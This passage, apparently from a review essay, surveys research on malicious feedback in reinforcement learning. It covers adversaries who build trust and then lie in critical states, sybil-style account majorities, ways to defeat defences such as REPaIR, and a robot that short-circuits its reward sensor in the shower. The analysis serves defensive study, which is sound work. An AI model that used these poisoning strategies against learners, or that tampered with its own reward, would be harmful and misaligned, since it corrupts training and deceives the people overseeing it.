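When malicious workers made up 10% of the workforce, the attack raised the average error under CRH to 93.69. This error is the squared distance between the consensus before and after the attack, so it corresponds to a shift of about 9.7 points on a 200-point scale. The original consensus may itself have differed from the true value. At this attack size, Fang and colleagues add four malicious workers, only one of whom scores any given target text. If all eleven workers scoring that text had equal weight, the malicious worker would have to answer more than 100 points away from the honest average to move it by 9.7 points.

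Each false score in the attack must lie within the range of the honest workers' scores for that text, so a check for outliers would not catch it. On texts where the malicious workers have little chance of moving the consensus, they give ordinary-looking answers, which raises their weight on other texts. When 20% of the workers were malicious, they ended up with higher weights than the honest workers. Malicious workers who answered at random within the honest range raised the error only slightly.

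Fang and colleagues propose two defences. Median-of-Weighted-Average sorts the answers to each item by size, splits them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages. It requires no knowledge of the attack. Maximize Influence of Estimation removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. It worked better, but it requires knowing that an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious, which a real operator would rarely know.

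Both defences substantially reduced the error but became less effective as the number of attackers grew. When 30% of the workers forecasting temperatures were malicious, the median defence still left an error of 14.57, or about 3.8 degrees. Neither defence identifies why an answer is wrong. Removing the most influential workers could also remove an honest expert who is right when most others are wrong.

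These results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The attackers in the labelling experiments could see honest workers' answers, and a person advising a robot may not know what the other advisers have said. But the experiments also count every target item equally, which leaves out one of the adversary's main advantages. A game or a robot's task can have a few states in which one mistake does more harm than a hundred ordinary ones.

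### When to spend a reputation

Economists studied the same problem long before these attacks. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. That person can show reliability only through actions, and so becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. This gives an enemy a reason to act like a friend for a while, and Sobel describes when the enemy gains by exploiting that reputation.

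An adversary's best time to lie depends on the stakes. Suppose a single lie would permanently end a trainer's influence. In the 100-state task, lying in an ordinary state would then do 1 unit of damage and give up the chance to do 100 later, so a patient adversary waits for a critical state. An owner who starts every new trainer on low-stakes tasks will expose impatient adversaries, but a patient one will give good feedback until the stakes rise.

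Theorists have also asked whether an adversary benefits from building trust first when the stakes never change. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) analyses a system that repeatedly predicts a yes/no outcome from the advice of two experts. The honest expert is right with probability μ. The malicious one always knows the outcome and can tell the truth or lie. The system predicts the weighted average of their answers, and its loss is the distance between that prediction and the truth. It then updates the weights by the multiplicative weights method, which multiplies the weight of any expert who was wrong by a fixed number ε less than 1.

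A malicious expert who must fix the whole plan in advance gains almost nothing by building credit. Etesami and colleagues prove that lying every time does nearly as much damage as the best possible plan, and that the gap becomes negligible as the number of rounds grows. They conclude from this that the method is not very robust.

Their own formula supports a more reassuring reading. With equal starting weights and ε = 1/e, about 0.37, the constant liar's weight falls so fast that the total extra loss over any number of rounds is less than one wrong prediction. If even an adversary's best fixed plan adds a negligible loss per round, the method works well against adversaries who cannot adapt.

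Adversaries who can adapt do better. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, give a simple strategy with two steps. The malicious expert lies until a lie costs them some weight, which happens when the honest expert is right. They then tell the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores the weight, and start lying again. The average loss per round is

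1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − ρ′)

where ρ is the malicious expert's share of the weight before the costly lie and ρ′ is the share after it. The honest expert's own mistakes account for 1 − μ, and the remaining term is the extra damage.

With μ = 0.8, ε = 1/e and equal starting weights, ρ is 0.5 and ρ′ is 0.27, so the average loss rises from 0.2 to about 0.237. Over 1,000 rounds, that increase totals about 37 units of loss, while lying every time adds less than one unit. The best adaptive strategy may do more damage, but Bayraktar and colleagues prove that it cannot push the long-run average above 1 − μ², which is 0.36 here.

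The malicious expert following the two-step strategy lies in 20% of rounds over the long run, as often as the honest expert is wrong, so both would have an estimated accuracy of 0.8. The strategy depends on when the expert lies, so counting errors cannot reveal it.

Bayraktar and colleagues also found that the extra loss per round tends to zero if the system shrinks its weight changes over time, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Each truthful answer then restores less weight, which narrows the gap between ρ and ρ′ that the adversary exploits. Yamagata and colleagues' decay factor instead keeps α from shrinking so that the learner can notice when a trainer's accuracy changes, but this also lets an adversary rebuild a damaged rating.

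Smaller weight changes would not protect the system if some rounds mattered more than others. Suppose the malicious expert tells the truth in 95 rounds out of 100 and lies in the five critical ones, while the honest expert has μ = 0.8. On average, the malicious expert's share of the weight rises in 19 of the ordinary rounds, when only the honest expert is wrong, and falls in four of the critical ones, when only the malicious expert is wrong. That share therefore approaches 1. The system has correctly identified the expert who makes fewer errors, but with the losses used earlier, it ends up losing about 500 per 100 rounds, compared with 119 if it had listened only to the honest expert.

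### The price of camouflage

A defender of accuracy estimates can reply that this good behaviour works against the adversary's own aim, because a trainer who must be right 95% of the time to keep a high rating gives the learner a lot of help. If a rating system forces an adversary to behave that well, it has already prevented most of the damage.

Whether the learner does better with the trainer than without one depends on how much more harm critical errors do than other errors. Suppose that, without a trainer, the learner would make the wrong move in the same proportion of every kind of state. The table shows how the trainer's net effect in the 100-state task changes as critical errors become more harmful.

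| Cost of one critical error | Expected cost of following the honest trainer | Cost of following the targeted trainer | Unaided error rate above which the targeted trainer still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 7.25 | 50 | 34% |
| 100 | 29.75 | 500 | 84% |

When all errors carry the same penalty, the reply is right, because the targeted trainer does no more harm than the honest one and nearly any beginner would benefit from listening to either. When a critical error carries a penalty of 100, the targeted trainer's help makes up for the damage only if the learner would be wrong at least 84% of the time on its own. The reply therefore holds for an adversary who wants the learner to perform badly in general, but mostly fails for one who wants a particular failure and doesn't mind if the learner does well at everything else.

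To appear reliable, an adversary must also know the right answer most of the time and know which states are critical. Etesami and colleagues show that, in the worst case, an expert who knows nothing about the outcomes can do no better than answer by tossing a coin. Some of this knowledge may be easy to get, however. The malicious workers in Miao and colleagues' attack did not need to know the true labels, because they could copy the honest majority.

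An adversary who alternates between honest and dishonest periods must be honest most of the time to keep a good rating. Under the same simplified version of Yamagata and colleagues' rule, 33 updates of lying bring a rating from 0.95 to below one half, and 117 updates of good feedback bring it back from one half to 0.95. Such an adversary could lie about 22% of the time and keep a rating above one half for nearly the whole cycle. This calculation overstates how quickly the rating falls in response to lies, but also how quickly it recovers afterward.

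The learner can make this strategy harder to sustain by weighting each error by the damage it does instead of just counting errors. In the multiplicative weights example, if each wrong answer reduced an expert's weight in proportion to the damage, the malicious expert would lose 400 units of credit in the critical rounds for every 19 gained in the ordinary ones, and would soon have no influence. Hosseini and colleagues' trust values already work somewhat like this, because a wrong choice between two clips changes a trainer's trust in proportion to the difference in their rewards. A trainer who starts at zero trust, then makes 95 correct choices where the difference is 1 and five wrong ones where it is 100, would be pushed towards negative trust.

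This correction works only if the learner already has accurate rewards for the critical states. A learner with an environment reward can learn them by making the serious mistakes itself. If the learner has only trainers' comparisons of clips, a trusted adversary can get a dangerous clip a high reward. The lie then looks like a correct answer about an important state and raises the adversary's rating further.

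## The view that limiting each trainer's influence makes diagnosis unnecessary

If no single trainer could change the policy much, the learner would not need to identify malicious trainers. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* takes this approach for a community whose members must decide whom to deal with. Its protocol limits the damage from each "malicious or incompetent user" without distinguishing between the two.

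Limiting each trainer's influence is attractive because it stops a trainer from gaining influence by repeating a lie. Without a limit, the targeted trainer with C = 0.95 could outweigh two honest trainers with C = 0.8 by repeating the same lie in a critical state. Suppose the learner lets no trainer change the odds of any one move by more than a factor of 4, however many verdicts they give. The honest trainers together multiply the odds of the right move by 16, and the targeted trainer divides them by 4. A learner that starts from even odds then gives the right move a probability of 80%, and further lies in that state don't lower it.

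### Learning from corrupted episodes

Research on corruption-robust learning turns this idea into a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee is an upper limit on the learner's regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. The limit holds against every adversary within a corruption budget B (written B here because C already stands for accuracy), and it rises as B grows.

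*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that plays many short episodes, B of which an adversary controls. In those episodes the adversary can set the rewards and change where each move leads, which is more than a lying trainer could do. The adversary can use all B episodes at the start, when ordinary algorithms do most of their exploring, and this can do those algorithms lasting damage.

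Their method runs several base learners side by side. The first keeps data from about half the episodes, the next from about a quarter, the next from about an eighth, and so on. If the adversary corrupts 500 episodes out of 10,000, the base learner that keeps one episode in 512 will have about 20 episodes, of which about one is corrupt. It learns slowly, but corruption has little effect on it. The method therefore uses its data to rule out poor actions for the faster base learners. Since each level of corruption has a base learner suited to it, the user doesn't have to specify B.

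However, the guarantee weakens quickly. According to *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021), its limit on regret grows as B√T + B² in the worst case, where B is the number of corrupted episodes and T is the number of steps. If we ignore constants and the size of the task, the limit over 10,000 steps is 1,100 with ten corrupted episodes and 20,000 with 100. The second figure is twice the most a learner could lose when each step is worth at most 1. The 2021 paper's own method has a limit in which corruption adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, but Lykouris and colleagues object that this method is computationally inefficient. They also show that some damage is unavoidable, because in the worst case an adversary can make the learner lose the full value of every corrupted episode.

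### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a setting closer to that of a trainer who compares two options. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions in each round and is told only which one the trainer prefers. In this paper, an adversary sees the pair and the honest answer, then decides whether to flip it, up to B times in total. Even the honest answers contain random error, whose probability follows a curve such as the logistic function.

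The learner describes each action by d numerical features and estimates how much each feature is worth. Before it uses an answer, it calculates how uncertain it still is about that kind of comparison, given the comparisons it has already seen. The answer then gets the weight

weight = min(1, α / uncertainty)

where α is proportional to √d / B. With d = 10 and B = 500, α is about 0.0063 (taking the slope term κ, explained below, as 1). A comparison with an uncertainty of 1 gets a weight of 0.0063, and one with an uncertainty of 0.1 gets ten times as much. Weight times uncertainty can never exceed α, so each false answer can add at most 0.0063 to the error in the learner's estimates. All 500 together can add at most 3.2, which is about as much as the ordinary random errors might add anyway.

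The weight depends on what the learner is comparing, not on who answered. An honest answer about an unfamiliar situation therefore gets the same small weight as a lie, and the learner needs more answers before it can act on any of them.

### What 500 false answers cost

Di and colleagues prove that the regret of this method grows no faster than

(d√T + dB) / κ

apart from constants and logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general. The term κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. Setting κ to 1 gives the simplest version of the calculation. With d = 10 and T = 10,000 rounds, the first term is 1,000. If 5% of the answers are false, B is 500 and the second term is 5,000.

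| Rounds | False answers | d√T | dB | Sum per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 (0.05%) | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 (5%) | 10,000 | 500,000 | 0.51 |

The two terms are equal when B = √T, so in 10,000 rounds the false answers start to dominate at 1%. The lower half of the table matters more for the view that caps are enough. If an adversary can tell only 500 lies in total, the regret per round falls towards zero as training goes on. But if an adversary supplies a fixed 5% of the answers, as one malicious trainer who always lies would in a permanent team of 20, the limit stays at about half a unit per round however long training lasts.

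These figures are also too optimistic for people who answer according to the logistic formula. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the largest gap between two actions is 2, where the slope of the logistic curve is about 0.105. Dividing by this slope raises the limit on regret for 500 lies in 10,000 rounds from 6,000 to about 57,000. The most the learner could lose is 40,000, since Di and colleagues count the shortfall of both actions in each round. The limit therefore guarantees nothing about this run, though the formula still shows how regret grows. With a million rounds and the same 500 lies, the limit is about 143,000 out of a possible 4 million, which is a useful guarantee.

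Di and colleagues also give a version for the logistic curve that removes κ from the first term but not from the term for false answers. They explain that an adversary who sees each pair can reserve its lies for comparisons where the curve is nearly flat. The curve is nearly flat when one action is far better than the other, so the method is worst at handling lies about obvious and important choices.

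### A few lies in critical states

An adversary can do a lot of harm within a small budget. In the 100-state task from the previous section, the learner visits every state 100 times in 10,000 rounds. A targeted trainer who lies on every visit to the five critical states tells 500 lies. The limit of 6,000 critical errors is twelve times the number of critical visits, so the learner could fail on every one of those visits without exceeding it.

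An adversary with a single target needs even less. One hundred lies are enough to cover every visit to one critical state, and in the table, 100 lies only double the limit. A learner could stay well within its guarantee and still fail in that state every time.

Defenders of the approach can fairly answer that even with no lies the limit would be 1,000, which could not rule out 500 critical failures either. The weakness comes from judging a learner by its total loss, and honest feedback doesn't remove it. They can also point out that the adversary eventually runs out of lies. If honest answers follow the 100 lies about the critical state, they will equal the lies in number after another 10,000 rounds and outnumber them from then on. That is good enough for Pac-Man, where losing a game only loses the player points, but it is much less reassuring for a robot that looks after frail patients,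 because by then the first failure would already have caused harm.

### Who sets the budget

Di and colleagues' learner uses B to set its weights, so somebody has to guess B in advance. If the guess is too high, the regret limit includes a penalty for false answers that nobody gave, even when everybody is honest. The limit grows in proportion to T if the guess is too low, which is no guarantee. A guess of √T is a natural compromise because it adds no more than the learner's ordinary regret, but over 10,000 rounds it protects against only 100 false answers.

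Lykouris and colleagues avoid this guess because their adversary sees the learner's policy for an episode but must decide whether to corrupt the episode before the learner plays it. An adversary who wants to lie only beside the ghost would therefore use up budget on games in which Pac-Man never meets the ghost. A person who marks a move or compares two clips sees the behaviour first and can wait for the right moment to lie. Di and colleagues report an earlier proof about adversaries with that advantage. If an algorithm is nearly optimal when nobody lies, its average regret is not guaranteed to fall to zero once the number of lies reaches roughly √T.

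Newer work still depends on the guess. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives the learner an upper limit on the number of flipped answers and lets the adversary see each honest answer before choosing whether to flip it. The learner gets only one answer for each stretch of behaviour, so it can't detect a flipped answer by asking the same question again.

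An operator can sometimes calculate the budget from the number of trainers. If 20 trainers each give 500 answers and the operator is confident that at most one of them is malicious, B is 500. This works only if the operator knows that the 20 accounts belong to 20 different people. The budget must also cover consistent honest mistakes, since a trainer who always misjudges the same move has the same effect as one who deliberately flips those answers.

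Another defence relies on an assumption about the attacker's methods instead of a budget. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers an attacker who changes the rewards just enough to make a chosen policy the best by a small margin. Any action the attacker had to make look worse then ends up below the chosen one by exactly that margin. The learner uses this pattern to work out which true rewards are possible, then picks the policy with the best worst-case score across them. In a small example with four states, the attacker's policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defended learner scored 0.03 and the best policy scored 0.34. The defence recovered about 60% of the loss without any limit on how much the attacker could change. But an attacker who knew about the defence could make some actions look worse than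 necessary, which would obscure the pattern.

### Removing the reason to lie

A different approach is to design the learning rule so that trainers gain nothing by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies trainers who have their own preferences and may misreport them to shift the final policy in their favor. A method is strategyproof if no trainer can get a policy they like better by misreporting, whatever the other trainers do.

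They show that existing methods fail this test, using an example with only two trainers. One trainer cares only about how fast a delivery robot is, and the other only about how quiet it is. Option A offers half a unit of speed and half a unit of quiet, and option B offers three-quarters of a unit of speed and no quiet. A method that adds up the reported values picks A, by 1 to 0.75. If the first trainer pretends to dislike quiet as strongly as the second likes it, the two reports on quiet cancel out. B then wins by 0.75 to 0.5, so the first trainer gets more speed and the second gets no quiet.

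One trainer in a large group can do far more damage by exaggerating about something that nobody cares about. Suppose ten trainers each put a value of 0.1 on a feature that option A supplies almost in full. An eleventh trainer cares only about a second feature, and option B supplies just 0.01 of it. B also supplies a lot of a third feature, which nobody values. The eleventh trainer claims to value this third feature at 1, as much as the other ten together value theirs. The others honestly report no interest in it, so nothing offsets the claim and B wins narrowly. The group's total benefit falls from about 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss can get arbitrarily close to the largest possible in this setting.

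Removing all temptation to give dishonest feedback can greatly reduce the total value to trainers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k trainers, any strategyproof method can do as badly as 1/k of the best possible total. The proof treats each action as a candidate in an election and relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which any voting rule that can elect three or more candidates and never rewards a dishonest vote must always follow one particular voter. Suppose ten trainers each have a different favourite action, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all ten rate one compromise action at nearly 1. The compromise would bring a total of nearly 10, but a rule that follows one trainer picks that trainer's favourite and brings a total of about 1.

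### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by restricting the problem. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a separate reward model, with a range of plausible values, to each trainer's comparisons. It then takes the median across trainers for each feature, much as Fang and colleagues' defence does for crowdsourced answers, and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the data allow.

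With a median, the eleventh trainer's exaggeration has no effect, because ten of the eleven reported values for the third feature are zero. A trainer who wants more of a feature gains nothing by exaggerating. If the median is positive, the policy already supplies the feature, and if it is negative, raising a value that was already above the median does not change the median.

This reasoning assumes that the policy can change each feature independently, which many tasks don't allow. The delivery robot, for example, could only go faster by making more noise. The learner also has to estimate each trainer's values from a limited number of comparisons, which leaves trainers a small incentive to lie. This incentive shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per trainer, provided that those comparisons cover every kind of policy that a lie might produce.

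The shortfall from the best policy has a limit that grows as

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

if we leave out constants, logarithms and how well the comparisons cover the best policy. With ten features and 100 trainers, the first term is about 0.32. To bring the second term down to the same size, each of the 100 trainers would have to make a million comparisons. The true requirement may be far lower, because the best lower limit that Kleine Buening and colleagues give is only √(d/n), without the factor of k.

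Another difficulty is that the first term may not shrink as expected when more trainers join. It shrinks if the median approaches the average, as it does in a balanced group. But suppose six of ten trainers mildly want a care robot to move faster and rate speed at +0.1 each, while the other four know that speed would hurt patients and rate it at −1. The average is −0.34 but the median is +0.1, so the robot speeds up. The same split among 1,000 trainers gives the same average and median.

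*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) suggests that exaggeration may be a smaller problem than these results imply. When trainers' choices involve no randomness, trainers can misreport which option they prefer but not how strongly. In that case, ordinary learning from comparisons approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote. When choices are somewhat random, the departure from this rule shrinks exponentially as trainers become more decisive. This argument is weakest for close calls, where people's choices are least consistent.

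Operators can also try to reward trainers for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage people to give their true opinions even when nobody can check the answer, and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a method intended to give honest workers more influence or more money over the long run. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications. Payments would also do little to stop an adversary who gains more from the robot's failure than from the fee.

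Strategyproofness does not protect against someone who wants the robot to fail, because that person can harm the owner by reporting their real preference. The median still helps as long as saboteurs are a minority, because the median for each feature then lies between the lowest and highest values that the other trainers reported.

### The expert whom nobody supports

A cap on influence limits experts as well as saboteurs. In Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man, it is safe to follow right behind the ghost. Suppose that one trainer with C = 0.95 knows this and approves of the move, while two trainers with C = 0.8 don't and mark it wrong on every visit. Without a cap, the learner gives the move a probability of 54% after one visit and about 85% after ten. If no trainer can change the odds by more than a factor of 4, the probability is 20% and stays there. The learner ends up ignoring a lone expert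 through the same arithmetic that protected it from a lone saboteur.

Research on recommender systems has put a minimum on the information lost this way. The threat in these systems is shills, accounts created to push a product up or down. A summary from IGERT, an American research training programme, reports a 2008 proof by Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami that any system able to withstand n shills must, in the worst case, discard about log n units of information from each genuine rater. Withstanding 1,000 shills therefore means discarding only three times as much as withstanding ten. The loss is minor for a rater with a long record, but someone who knows one important thing and says it once may have their whole contribution discarded.

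Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, propose limits that change over time, so that a participant's influence can grow. This would let the Pac-Man expert earn a higher cap by being right about other moves. But a targeted trainer could earn one the same way, and the learner would again have to judge trainers by their records.

Another reply is to let users accept different results. The guarantee in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can coexist and a minority can keep relying on its own experts. That works when each user decides whom to trust. But a robot in a hospital ward has one policy for everybody, so its owner still has to decide whether the one trainer who disagrees with the rest is an expert or a saboteur.

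## Whether feedback alone can reveal intent, and which outside checks help

Collecting more feedback will show an owner how the trainers disagree and in which situations. It won't show who is right, let alone whether a dissenting trainer is an expert or a saboteur, unless the owner adds either an assumption about the trainers or evidence about the right answer from a source other than the trainers.

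### The same answers from opposite goals

The comparison formula that Hosseini and colleagues use shows why. The probability that a trainer prefers clip A to clip B depends on the trainer's trust value t and on the clips' rewards only through the product

t × (R(A) − R(B))

If A's reward is two points higher than B's, a reliable trainer with t = 1 prefers A 88% of the time, and an inverted trainer with t = −1 prefers it 12% of the time. The formula predicts the same percentages if B is two points better and the trainers' t values are swapped, because t times the reward difference is still (−1) × (−2) = 2 for the first trainer and 1 × (−2) = −2 for the second.

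The same thing happens with any number of clips and trainers. Either the first trainer is honest and A is better, or the first trainer is inverted and B is better. Any given set of answers has the same probability under both explanations, so collecting more comparisons would not help tell them apart.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this reversal is the only important thing the comparisons leave open. A chain of comparisons made by trainers with nonzero trust must link every clip to every other. Those trainers must also form a chain in which each trainer and the next have compared the same pair of clips, and the two clips must differ in reward. If we also fix the largest trust value at a size of 1, the trainers' choice probabilities determine all the trust values and rewards, up to adding a constant to every reward or reversing the sign of every trust value and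 reward. Adding a constant is harmless, but reversing the signs produces a learner that seeks the worst behaviour.

The theorem assumes that each trainer has one trust value for all situations, so it doesn't cover a targeted trainer. It doesn't cover the robot experiments either, because their trainers never judged the same pair of clips.

### Letting the majority decide

A learner still has to choose one of the two signs. TriTrust-PBRL starts with equal rewards and equal trust, so the majority of trainers in effect makes this choice. Trainers who agree with that choice then gain trust, which pushes the rewards further in the same direction.

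Hosseini and colleagues tested this with simulated trainers, using 200 runs per group. They counted a run as correct if the learned reward correlated above 0.5 with the true reward. They also tried starting the reward model with large random differences between clips.

| Group of trainers | Correct runs, equal rewards at the start | Correct runs, large random differences at the start |
|---|---|---|
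| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 inverted | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 inverted | 0% | 62.5% |

When the starting rewards were equal, the majority of trainers always prevailed, whether or not they were honest. When the starting rewards were large and random, the learner favored some choices before anyone had given feedback, and it rated trainers by how well they agreed with those preferences.

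They then tried all 66 possible mixes of ten reliable, random and inverted trainers. Starting from equal rewards, the learner found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable trainers outnumbered inverted ones, and in about half when their numbers were equal. When inverted trainers were in the majority, the learner gave them positive trust and gave the reliable trainers negative trust. An owner who looked at these values would wrongly conclude that the system was working well and had identified a few adversarial trainers.

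An adversary can therefore win by opening enough accounts, such as four inverted accounts against three honest trainers. The owner can guard against this by checking who the trainers are, which requires information that the feedback doesn't contain.

### One trainer and two possible motives

The same ambiguity arises with a single trainer, who can't be outvoted by others. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer trying to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. It describes the person with a reward function R, which represents their goal, and a planner p, which turns that goal into the behaviour p(R) and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

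Every planner has an opposite, −p, which does with any goal what p would do with the reverse of that goal. It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

Someone who is good at getting what they want behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is consistently bad at getting it. Watching longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

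A saboteur who reverses every judgment in Pac-Man therefore leaves the same recordings as a well-meaning trainer who has mixed up the two keys. Similarly, a trainer who is wrong in only five states could be a saboteur or someone who has misunderstood those states.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior is not a reliable way to find their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the goal. Converting an explanation into its opposite only requires reversing two signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. Some absurd explanations are also among the simplest, such as that the person has no goals and just follows a fixed rule, or that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. The second would mean that a trainer who pressed "b" by accident wanted to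 press it. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than these.

People still routinely judge each other's motives, and they often agree. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they can do this because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes others are likely to make. The owner of a learner can use such assumptions too. For example, a trainer who gets every verdict in Pac-Man wrong probably knows the game, so unless the trainer mixed up the keys, the errors suggest sabotage. But these assumptions are about people in general, and an adversary who knows which mistakes look innocent can imitate them.

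Feedback can show how well a trainer agrees with a reference, such as the other trainers, the learner's policy or a known answer. If the reference is right, that agreement measures the trainer's accuracy. This is often enough for the learner, which should ignore praise for a move into the ghost whatever the trainer's motive. The motive matters when the owner wants to predict future feedback. A trainer who mixed up the keys will probably improve once someone points it out, but a saboteur may switch to less obvious false feedback.

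### Checking feedback against the score

When the task has an environment reward, that reward is the most convenient reference for checking feedback. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, uses it in an algorithm called REPaIR, which keeps a separate trust value for the feedback on each action in each state. For each of these state-action pairs, the learner stores the highest total reward from any episode that included it. It then rescales the stored values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Praise gets a trust value equal to the pair's rescaled value, and criticism gets one minus that value. The learner keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and discards the rest.

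Checking feedback against the game's score would quickly expose a trainer who praised a move straight into the ghost. Every game with that move ends in a loss of about 500 points, so the learner would give the praise a trust value near 0 and treat it as criticism, even if the trainer had a good record elsewhere on the board. However, the learner has to make the fatal move at least once to find this out.

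Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR on a simulated task of putting four objects in one bin and two in another. The simulated trainer gave correct feedback in a randomly chosen share of the states and wrong feedback in the rest. They compared policy shaping with REPaIR at C = 0.8 to policy shaping without it at ten settings of C. When feedback was correct in 40% of states, the version with REPaIR did better than all ten. When feedback was correct in 80% of states, it did better than five, about as well as three and worse than two. It outperformed a learner that received no feedback only when feedback was correct in at least 60% of states.

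Another experiment tested REPaIR on a robot arm that had to grasp a cup. The feedback came from a camera system that sometimes lost sight of the cup when the arm blocked its view. Over five runs each, REPaIR scored 1,788 on average, compared with 1,680 for policy shaping with C = 0.8 and 1,027 with C = 0.2. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44), so the experiment mainly shows that the method can run on real hardware.

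An adversary would choose states deliberately rather than at random. REPaIR stores only the best score that followed each move, so the adversary could praise moves that usually fail but have succeeded at least once. Suppose the stored best scores range from −500 to 500, and a move near the ghost gets Pac-Man caught in nine games out of ten but once led to a score of 480. Praise for this move gets a trust value of (480 + 500) / 1,000 = 0.98, so the learner keeps the praise. Honest criticism of the move gets a trust value of 0.02. In the policy-shaping tests, REPaIR reversed any feedback with a trust value of 0.05 or less, so it would turn this criticism into praise. Using the average score instead of the best would fix this example, but good moves would then be rated lower because of bad moves later in the same games.

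The score also has to measure everything the owner cares about. If a care robot earns points only for finishing its tasks quickly, an adversary can praise rough handling of patients and the praise will agree with the score. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues state that their method needs a correct reward function, and a learner that has only comparisons between clips doesn't have one.

### Repetition and hesitation

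The way a person gives advice can also suggest that it is unreliable. In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert combine two signs of this kind with a check against the score, based on REPaIR's. Their method, LUNAA, calculates trust separately for each state and uses the lowest of the three values, so any one of them can make the learner distrust the advice.

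One sign is whether the adviser keeps recommending the same action. LUNAA looks at up to ten recent pieces of advice in a state. If an action makes up a share f of that advice, its consistency is

(f − 0.5) / 0.5

or zero if f is below one half. An honest adviser who recommends the right action eight times out of ten gets 0.6. An adversary who recommends the same harmful action ten times out of ten gets a perfect 1. Consistency therefore helps to detect people who are guessing, but it favours a disciplined liar.

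Scherf and colleagues found the same weakness in a small grid world where a simulated adviser was wrong in only one state. Using consistency and the score check together helped the agent learn faster than a baseline that simply relied less on the adviser over time, but only when the wrong advice varied. When the adviser repeated the same wrong action, the two checks gave no advantage, and both methods were slower than a learner with no adviser.

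The other sign is hesitation, which LUNAA measures from response times and facial movements. Adding simulated hesitation to the grid world made LUNAA learn faster than the baseline and the unaided learner, even when the wrong advice was consistent. But the simulated adviser looked unsure 95% of the time when its advice was wrong. When half of the wrong advice looked confident, LUNAA learned more slowly than it would have without advice.

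Real people can also be wrong without hesitating. Scherf and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to help a robot sort objects into boxes. In one task, the colours of the objects and boxes suggested sorting by colour, but the correct rule was to sort by weight. The volunteers got no feedback on the results and gave much more wrong advice about boxes than about routine steps such as grasping an object. Yet they chose boxes slightly faster, in a median of 1.60 seconds against 1.81 for routine steps. In another task, they knew that weight mattered and took 2.56 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object, against 1.27 for routine steps.

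Response times therefore indicate a trainer's doubt, which is only sometimes a sign of error. A saboteur who has decided in advance which lie to tell has no reason to be unsure, and could hide any remaining hesitation by pausing before every answer.

### Getting several reports on the same state

A learner can also compare reports from sources that are unlikely to fail together. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study learners whose observed reward may be false because of a broken sensor, a software bug or a supervisor's mistake. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

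If any kind of sensor error is possible, the robot faces the same problem as the learner with two camps of trainers. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. If we replace every true reward r with 1 − r and change the sensor's errors to match, the robot observes exactly the same numbers, but a policy that earned a true reward of 90 over 100 steps now earns 10. Everitt and colleagues prove that, whatever the robot does, its worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

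Knowing that only a few states have false rewards doesn't help an ordinary learner much. With 100 suspect states, at most two of which have false rewards, the learner's average loss per step can still be 0.99 out of a possible 1. The learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it never gets a reading that contradicts a false one.

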